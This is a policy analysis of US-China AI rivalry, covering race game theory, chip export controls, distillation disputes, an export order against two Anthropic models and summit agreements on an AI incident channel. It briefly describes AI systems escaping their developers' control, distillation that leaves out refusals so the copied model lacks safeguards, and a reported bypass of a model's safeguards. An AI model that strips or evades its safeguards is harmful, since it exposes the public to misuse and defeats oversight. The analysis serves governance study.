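Even states that care only about their own payoffs might not be deterred by a larger catastrophe (a higher D). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race however large the catastrophe is. The worked example shows one way this could happen. At D = 50, a state whose rival is racing holds back only because joining would raise the probability of disaster from 0.3 to 0.4. If a second racer added no risk, D would cancel out of the state's choice,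 and racing would always be the better response to a racing rival.

In this game, safety research helps states that would have raced anyway, but it could also tempt states that would otherwise have held back. If it halved the probability of a disaster, D = 20 would have the same effect as D = 10, and the states would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would race and get 2, which is better than the −2 from the more dangerous race but worse than the 6 from joint restraint.

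### How careful would racers be?

Real developers can also choose how carefully to race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this choice, with the following assumptions:

- Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
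- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing to another team is as bad as a disaster.

The model's Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. Less enmity or a higher μ always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too.

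Their less intuitive finding is that knowledge of capabilities can increase the danger. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), skill matters more (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (e = 0.5), skill matters less (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks, but a weak team can win only if its rival is also weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners on safety whenever a rival is close behind. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. That level is just low enough that overtaking the leader isn't worth the risk. Ignorance is safest in both rows, but the second row shows that public knowledge can be safer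 than private knowledge when enmity is low.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues adapt their model to two states and add luck. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how reliably better performance wins. At m = 0, each state has an even chance. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state has a 62 per cent chance of winning at m = 5 and a 99 per cent chance at m = 50.

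More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety does more to improve a state's chances of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether openness helps. States that learn about each other may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

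They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without proving how many it had. The United States feared it was behind and built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. By contrast, the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, was a public demonstration that pushed the United States into a close race in space. These cases make the theory plausible but are weak tests of it. The missile example mainly shows a state building more weapons, which isn't the same as taking less care over each one.

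American and Chinese AI systems are around half a year apart, and public tests reveal much of that gap. If a lead of a few weeks could decide the race, these models suggest that the two countries are in a dangerous position, because they are close and both know it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model on the Centre's website, gives some reason for optimism. In it, a laggard does not use a risky technology before catching up with the leader if the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

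The kind of information governments share matters. Evidence that advanced systems escape their operators' control may raise a rival's estimate of D, but a detailed score showing how close the rival is to winning could encourage it to cut corners on safety. Neither *Racing to the Precipice* nor the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues includes negotiation, so neither shows whether the same information would help rivals reach an agreement.

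### Restraint by trust or by threat

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, challenge supporters of a race on their own assumptions. These supporters expect artificial superintelligence, a system that vastly exceeds human performance at almost all cognitive tasks, to give the first state that builds it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument, along with the assumption that governments are rational and understand what is at stake. They then describe three dangers:

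- War. A system that could disarm a nuclear power would threaten its survival, so a state that was losing might attack the leader's data centres before the system was ready. The leader could try to keep its project secret, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. If spies could steal the results, the lead would shrink anyway.
- Loss of control. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also threaten the state that built it. To gain such an advantage before other countries caught up, it would probably have to improve very fast, leaving its developers little time to learn how to control it.
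- Concentrated power. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American victory could therefore destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

They conclude that the race resembles a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is worthwhile if there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the rival will too. They infer that states could cooperate even if their means of checking on each other were far from perfect.

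This conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive and do not seek dominance for its own sake. But the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance", according to Rendall and colleagues. A government that valued dominance enough would prefer winning to joint restraint, which could turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Its leaders might also be more confident than scientists that they could control the system.

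Supporters of a race also argue that a lead gives the leader time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead for extra work on keeping the system under control. *Racing to the Precipice* offers some support. In its model, the leading team takes more care when its lead is larger, provided the teams know each other's capabilities. But the model doesn't let losing teams attack the winner. If they could, a large lead might provoke the war that Katzke and Futerman fear, while a small one would leave little time for safety.

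*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of attack could create stability. Its proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is modelled on nuclear deterrence. If a state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Knowing this, no state should expect to win by racing while its rivals hold back. In the worked example, deterrence is meant to reduce the lone racer's prize, which talks cannot change. At D = 5, with the risk of disaster unchanged, that prize would have to fall from 10 to below 7.5 before restraint became the better response to a restrained rival.

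The weakness of this proposal is that a state must know when to attack, and the attack must work. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the proposal's central assumption is that there is a level of progress rivals can detect and stop in time to prevent a superintelligence. A nuclear power decides whether to retaliate after an attack, but a state threatening sabotage would have to act on an estimate of what its rival's computers were about to achieve. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that seems harmless, although they think a visible surge in AI capability could change this.

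Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence. They question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are probably only months apart. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the most plausible route to dominance is AI research that runs without human help. If it sped up progress enough, a lead of months could matter much more.

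Relying on the threat of sabotage to keep the peace would be dangerous, because a false alarm could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. Trust is safer if governments accept that winning the race would endanger them too. Both approaches require each country to see what the other is building, which may not be possible.

### Are the racers really two states?

Each country has several frontier developers that compete for customers, staff and investment. Even if every Chinese developer stopped work, OpenAI would still have reason to hurry because Anthropic and Google would continue. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave this domestic race in place unless it came with rules for companies.

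More competitors can make a race much more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, with e = 1 and μ = 2, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the probability of disaster from 0 to 60 per cent when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When capabilities are public, the probability rises from 42 to 67 per cent. These figures are based on the assumption that firms are as hostile to one another as rival states might be, which is probably too pessimistic, because a firm that loses to a domestic competitor may lose money but doesn't have to fear a foreign army.

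On the other hand, firms may have less to lose from a disaster than their governments do. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to companies and notes its assumption that a disaster affects all of them equally. A disaster may affect the public more than any company. A company facing bankruptcy might rate a disaster at D = 5 when its government rates it at D = 20. The government would then want restraint if it trusted its rival, while the company would race regardless.

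National law can change the company's calculation. Liability for harm would raise the company's D, and a ban on certain experiments would take away the choice. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite a model of a race within one country in which government purchasing and taxes on the technology encourage firms to cooperate.

Treating the countries as two players still makes sense for decisions about war, sabotage or treaties, which governments make, but it is misleading for judging whether a country will keep a promise to slow down. Suppose Beijing is 80 per cent sure that Washington sincerely intends to restrain American developers, but there are five developers, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of complying. The chance that all five comply is 59 per cent, which reduces Beijing's confidence in American restraint to 47 per cent. At D = 20, that is just too low for restraint to be Beijing's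 better choice. A domestic law that made the companies comply would bring Beijing's confidence back to 80 per cent.

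## How do chip controls and accusations of copying affect safety talks?

Beijing's confidence in American restraint also depends on Washington's chip policy. Since October 2022, the United States has limited China's access to the advanced chips needed to train and run frontier AI. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips. In 2026 the United States accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and in June it barred foreigners from two models made by Anthropic. These measures mostly serve military and commercial aims, but they affect the relationship that safety talks rely on, and some of the same officials handle both the measures and the talks.

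### The controls from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, built up the restrictions in stages:

- October 2022: BIS restricted exports of advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. The aim was to slow China's military modernisation.
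- October 2023: BIS closed gaps in the first rule. It had judged chips partly by how fast they exchange data with one another, and now judged them by performance density, which is computing power relative to the size of the chip. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), it also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop buyers from sending chips on to China.
- December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. It also put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, whose members can receive controlled American goods only under licence, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).
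- January 2025: In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) notes that it controlled the export of model weights (a model's trained parameters) as well as chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

President Trump's second administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In the spring of 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the Biden administration had allowed, but by July it had reversed that decision. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) linked the softer policy to seeking leverage in trade talks. In September, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List to subsidiaries at least half owned by a company on the list, which China's commerce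 ministry called "extremely egregious", according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. In November, shortly after Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, BIS (2025) suspended the new rule for a year.

### A chip that both governments restrict

In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remain off limits, but no Chinese chip yet matches it.

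The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences, and now it would consider each application on its merits. An exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The sales must not delay orders from American customers.
- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau must not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
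- An independent American laboratory must check samples from each shipment to confirm what the chips can do.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and military use is forbidden.

These conditions protect American supply and guard against unauthorised users. None of them requires a Chinese buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities or report incidents, although a licence would have been an obvious place to include such requirements.

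In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

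In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blames weak demand, describing a "paucity of orders" as the Chinese try to build their own chips. This is misleading about Chinese companies, which want more H200s than their government lets them import. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong in November awaiting Beijing's import approval. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier.

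Beijing is trying to relieve a chip shortage without becoming dependent on Nvidia. It reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should favour Chinese chips to run them. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) expected the purchases to ease the training bottleneck only temporarily.

The size of the stockpile is uncertain. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October. If those sales covered all 600,000 chips, each chip would have cost only $4,000. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the sales by then, or the two anonymous sources who described the stockpile may have overestimated it. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed products to China.

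### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026). These estimates explain why the new rule matters more than most earlier ones.

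BIS released the rule three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), it does three main things:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. If a data centre will not identify its customers, the supplier has to assume that it needs a licence.
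- Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Suppliers need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

The threshold for data centres is 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates it to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

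By a rough calculation, a developer below that threshold that ran its chips at 40 per cent of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic could do as much computation as Epoch estimates was used to train Kimi K2.5 in a little over seven months. Reaching the estimate for GPT-5 would take about seven years. The rule therefore leaves enough computing power for useful work, including safety research, but not for training frontier models.

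BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. BIS has not explained how it will decide them. The effect on Chinese developers will depend on how many licences it grants and how well it enforces the rule.

The reason for the rule's timing is disputed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of sending Nvidia chips to China. American intelligence reportedly suspects her of spying for China, which China denies, and Megaspeed denies breaking the law. In a post quoted by VOA, Rush Doshi, a China adviser to President Biden, attributed the rule to this scandal. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* offers another possible explanation, noting that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing before meeting Xi.

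Beijing could try to bargain if the rule is a negotiating tactic, as *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) implies it may be, but if the explanation is an American scandal, Beijing has little influence over it.

China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it contradicted what the two leaders had agreed. The commerce ministry asked for talks but threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China's strongest means of retaliation is probably its supply of rare earths, minerals that many high-tech products need. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* notes that the truce covering them expires on 10 January 2027.

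### The charge of copying

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026, OpenAI warned American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to reproduce its models' performance in this way, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other laboratories of "industrial-scale campaigns" against Claude. The White House made a similar accusation on 23 April, in a memo described in *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign* (Eadicicco, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that organisations based mainly in China were using tens of thousands of surrogate accounts to avoid detection.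 He promised to share information about these campaigns with American developers and to look for ways to hold the organisations accountable.

Kratsios also claimed that the copiers could deliberately remove a model's safeguards. This is plausible, because someone who collects only a model's useful answers, and leaves out its refusals, can train a new model that has its abilities but not its safeguards.

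But the public evidence is thin. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* reports that the memo names no specific Chinese model. The accusing developers hold the account records and have a commercial interest in restricting competitors. Kratsios also complained that copying could undo mechanisms for keeping models "ideologically neutral", which makes it easier for Beijing to treat the whole complaint as political.

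A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander", according to The American Conservative's *U.S. Accuses China of ‘Industrial-Scale’ AI theft*. In September, after several American agencies issued a joint advisory on the subject, China's commerce ministry said that distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use. It called the accusations groundless and said China would retaliate if Washington used them as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

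Kratsios agrees with the ministry that distillation can be legitimate, so the dispute is over whether particular companies used false accounts and broke a developer's terms. An independent examiner could help answer this by checking the account records, but American developers would have to show an outsider how they detect distillation campaigns.

### The order against Anthropic's models

The June order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 extended export controls from chips to the models themselves. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it was the first known use of such controls against a particular frontier model.

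The US government did not give China as its reason for directing Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details, but that the company understood the concern to be a way of bypassing the model's safeguards. The bypass would have let users use Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic objected that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw.

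The order applied to every foreign national, wherever they were, including those employed by Anthropic. As worded, it would also have covered the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute unless the government exempted them. The order was meant to keep a dangerous ability from attackers, but it could also have kept it from people who look for flaws in order to fix them.

In November, BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its general control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government can evidently still act against a single model by letter, which makes its next step hard for foreign partners to predict.

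### How the disputes reach safety talks

Negotiators already trade concessions on chips for concessions on minerals. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals to the United States. CNA notes that permission to sell the H200 chip followed trade negotiations. Published accounts of the Shenzhen summit describe no similar trade of chips for safety commitments. Such a trade might produce a stronger agreement, but either side could then suspend its safety commitments whenever a dispute over chips broke out.

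A government may also see a proposed limit as an attempt to hold it back. The closest documented example is China's answer to the distillation advisory. American officials had justified their complaint partly on safety grounds, and the ministry called it a pretext. Chinese officials use similar language about chips. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accuses Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress China's high-tech industries. An American negotiator who proposed limits on open-weight models would probably hear the same objection.

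The evidence that experts have lost contact is mixed. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote in May that unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts had quietly continued despite the tension (Xiao (2026), *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*). In September she warned that contact was shrinking, but she did not blame chip controls for ending any particular dialogue, so worsening relations in general may be a better explanation.

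Finally, politicians can use the race with China to argue against rules at home. Eadicicco reports that Trump, in his effort to keep the United States ahead, has pushed for federal AI regulation in place of state rules to speed up innovation. Critics warn that this could let companies avoid accountability. The argument could harm safety more than a cancelled meeting would, because the binding American rules on frontier safety come from states such as California. It would also weaken Washington's position abroad, since sharing incident reports depends on reporting rules at home.

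### Three views of the controls

People in both governments disagree about whether the controls help or hinder safety:

| View | American holders | Chinese holders | Evidence for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead gives leverage and time for safety | Scott Bessent; in part, Raja Krishnamoorthi | None among the officials and scholars discussed here | Chinese developers still want Nvidia chips | Washington has not visibly used the lead to obtain safety commitments |
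| Controls destroy trust and push China to make its own chips | Kevin Hassett and Jensen Huang, on the second point | Guo Jiakun; Xiao Qian, on trust | China protests at each new rule and favours domestic chips | Beijing also limits imports that Washington allows |
| Safety and chips can be kept apart | Scott Bessent | Xiao Qian | The leaders reached an understanding on military AI days after the November rule | The agreements so far have cost little |

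#### A lead as leverage and time

Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, says in Semafor's *Debatable* (2025) that chip controls "buy us critical time". He means time to win a race, and he also wants more spending on research and energy to help win it. Bessent connects the race to safety more directly, arguing that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using.

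The high price of H200 servers on the mainland shows that the controls make computing power scarcer for Chinese developers. Investors also seemed to expect the November rule to hurt Chinese developers, since shares in MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6 per cent the next day. If the controls keep Chinese open-weight models further behind, defenders have more time to repair their systems.

It is hard to show that chip controls have created extra time for safety work. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, while Washington repeatedly tightened the controls. The gap might have closed without them, but nobody can observe what would have happened. Extra time also helps only if developers and governments use it for safety, which the export rules don't require.

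The evidence that chip controls give Washington leverage in safety talks is even weaker. Washington has used chips to bargain over trade and minerals, but its conditions for H200 licences did not cover model safety. Threatening to withhold the H200 would now achieve little, because Beijing is itself keeping most of the chips out.

#### Lost trust and Chinese chips

Hassett, an economic adviser at the White House, and Huang both warned that refusing to sell to China would help Chinese chipmakers. They were worried about American market share rather than trust. Xiao's concern is closer to safety. She thinks that treating technology as a security matter deepens mistrust, and that cooperation becomes politically difficult if each side sees every advance by the other as a loss.

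After the November rule, shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent because investors expected more demand for domestic chips. That supports the prediction about supply. But the H200 case does not fit easily with Hassett and Huang's argument, since Washington allowed the sales and Beijing still protected its own industry. Years of controls may have convinced Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers, in which case one licence would not change its mind. It is equally possible that Beijing wants its own chips whatever Washington does.

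The claim about trust is also only partly right, because chip controls have clearly caused resentment but have not stopped the two sides from talking. The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when the controls of 2022 and 2023 were already in force. Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, within weeks of China's threat to retaliate over distillation, and the two sides have since agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other about serious AI incidents.

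#### Treasury against Commerce

The American government is divided over how strictly to apply the controls. On 13 November, Bessent complained on television that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had for months wanted to put Megaspeed on an export control list, but that "Commerce has the pen". The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) calls this an unusually public rebuke and cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on advanced chips.

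Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* reports that Commerce's BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and then referred the case to the Justice Department. Commerce has also defended licensed sales. Kessler argued in January that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry.

The Treasury appears to have won the argument over renting. BIS itself said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November rule, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A week after his complaint, Bessent played down the split and said everyone was following the president's instructions.

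Neither department has based its case on what would help safety talks. Their quarrel makes American promises harder for Beijing to interpret, because a concession from one department may be reversed under pressure from another.

#### Keeping the issues apart

Bessent takes a hard line on chips but sees no conflict between that and cooperation on safety. After the Shenzhen summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". Xiao also wants to protect safety talks from the wider rivalry but, unlike Bessent, she asks Washington to change how it thinks about China.

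On 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect, Xi met Trump for an hour. China's official account of the meeting called for closer coordination on AI safety and did not mention the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China had protested about the rule two days earlier, so it probably left the restrictions out to keep the summit friendly, not because it had accepted them.

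This is the best-supported of the three views, but only for modest forms of cooperation. A statement about human control or a hotline for reporting incidents does not require either side to give up chips, models or money. But Beijing could hardly discuss a limit on the computing power used to train frontier models without raising export controls, which already restrict that power for Chinese developers and leave American developers free to expand.

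## What have Washington and Beijing agreed, and would the incident channel work?

American and Chinese presidents have discussed the risks of AI at five meetings since November 2023. Officials also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and during trade negotiations in September 2026. The results are a statement on nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a plan for an incident channel, and several promises that only one government has described.

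| Meeting | What both governments reported | What only one side reported |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Plans for government talks on AI | – |
| Geneva, May 2024 | A constructive exchange of views | United States: concern about misuse of AI, including by China. China: objections to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
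| Beijing, May 2026 | A future dialogue on AI, though Washington confirmed it only in interviews | – |
| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue and the incident channel | United States: agreement to call AI "super intelligence". China: a planned memorandum between the armed forces |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A discussion of AI | United States: human involvement in major military decisions, and "joint guardrails" |

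Only the Lima statement both limits what the two countries may do with AI and appears in both governments' accounts.

### From Woodside to Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, near San Francisco. AI was a minor part of the meeting. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the main successes for the White House were a Chinese promise to curb trade in fentanyl ingredients and the resumption of talks between the two countries' militaries.

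The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the State Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recounts that the two sides issued no joint statement and started no project.

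Asia Society blames the failure of this channel mainly on its staffing. The officials were generalists who lacked both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them, so the channel did not survive the change of government in Washington. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Biden stayed in office for eight months after the first round and the two governments never held the second round they had agreed to. After Trump returned, his administration showed little interest in reviving the talks and concentrated on chips.

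The two sides also wanted different things from Geneva. According to Geopolitechs, Washington saw a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw the dialogue, like the earlier climate talks, as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations. China suspended the climate talks in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives. If Beijing values a dialogue mainly as a sign of good relations, it may cancel it when relations are bad, which is when a misunderstanding over AI would be most dangerous.

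The Lima statement came six months after Geneva, at Biden's last meeting with Xi as president. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) reports that China had never before said that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing had long resisted nuclear arms talks, and a brief attempt had stalled. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the White House said the leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". An official Chinese summary repeated the point about nuclear weapons.

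The statement covers only the final decision. Either country could use AI to detect an incoming attack or recommend a response, so a president could keep the promise and still approve a strike because of a false alarm from an AI system. Neither government gave up much by making the promise, since each had its own reasons to keep that decision under human control.

### A dialogue inside the trade talks

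On 19 May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Washington made no matching announcement, but Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed the plan on television. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump was less sure, telling Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", though he then said he wanted some.

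Asia Society took Washington's silence as an early sign that the two governments were unequally prepared. A simpler explanation may be that Trump had promised to win the AI race, so formally announcing safety talks with his main competitor would have been awkward.

The dialogue began four months later as part of trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session on AI, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

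Xi's state visit ended on 25 September, and both governments then published the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from each. They match closely, with two differences:

- The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".
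- The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and the State Council said "in November 2026".

The terminology could matter later, although the dates hardly matter. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". If a later administration used the term only for the most advanced systems rather than for all AI, the two governments could disagree about which incidents the channel covers. A shared list of examples would avoid this.

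The leaders also described the purpose of the talks differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi called for keeping AI under human control. Bessent was more specific, saying future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

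Cooperativa's *China y EE.UU. lograron acuerdo sobre carbón y abrieron canal de diálogo* (2026) compares the two announcements and notes that the Chinese one, from Xinhua, added a memorandum on communication and crisis prevention that the two armed forces would sign as soon as possible.

Placing the AI dialogue inside the trade talks means a decision on AI can reach both presidents quickly, because Bessent has Trump's confidence and already negotiates with He. The Geneva delegations had no comparable access. But Asia Society points out that the Treasury is not usually a major player in AI policy and that Bessent's small staff will struggle to coordinate the many agencies involved. The arrangement also exposes the dialogue to the trade dispute. If the trade truce collapses in January, the officials responsible for discussing a dangerous AI incident will also be fighting over tariffs and minerals.

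### What came out of Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, ahead of the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected Washington and Beijing to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The most specific result on AI comes from a television interview that Bessent gave the next day, in which he described an agreement on military decisions. The Straits Times quotes him putting it in three ways, which do not mean the same thing:

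- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Read literally, this covers a drone's choice of a single target.
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This leaves out smaller actions.
- No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This covers the start of an operation but perhaps not the decisions that follow.

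According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xinhua's account of what Xi told Trump, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is compatible with Bessent's but less specific. Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". He had used a similar phrase in September. Bessent had just returned from Shenzhen and was in a good position to know what the leaders said, but he was also presenting the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements.

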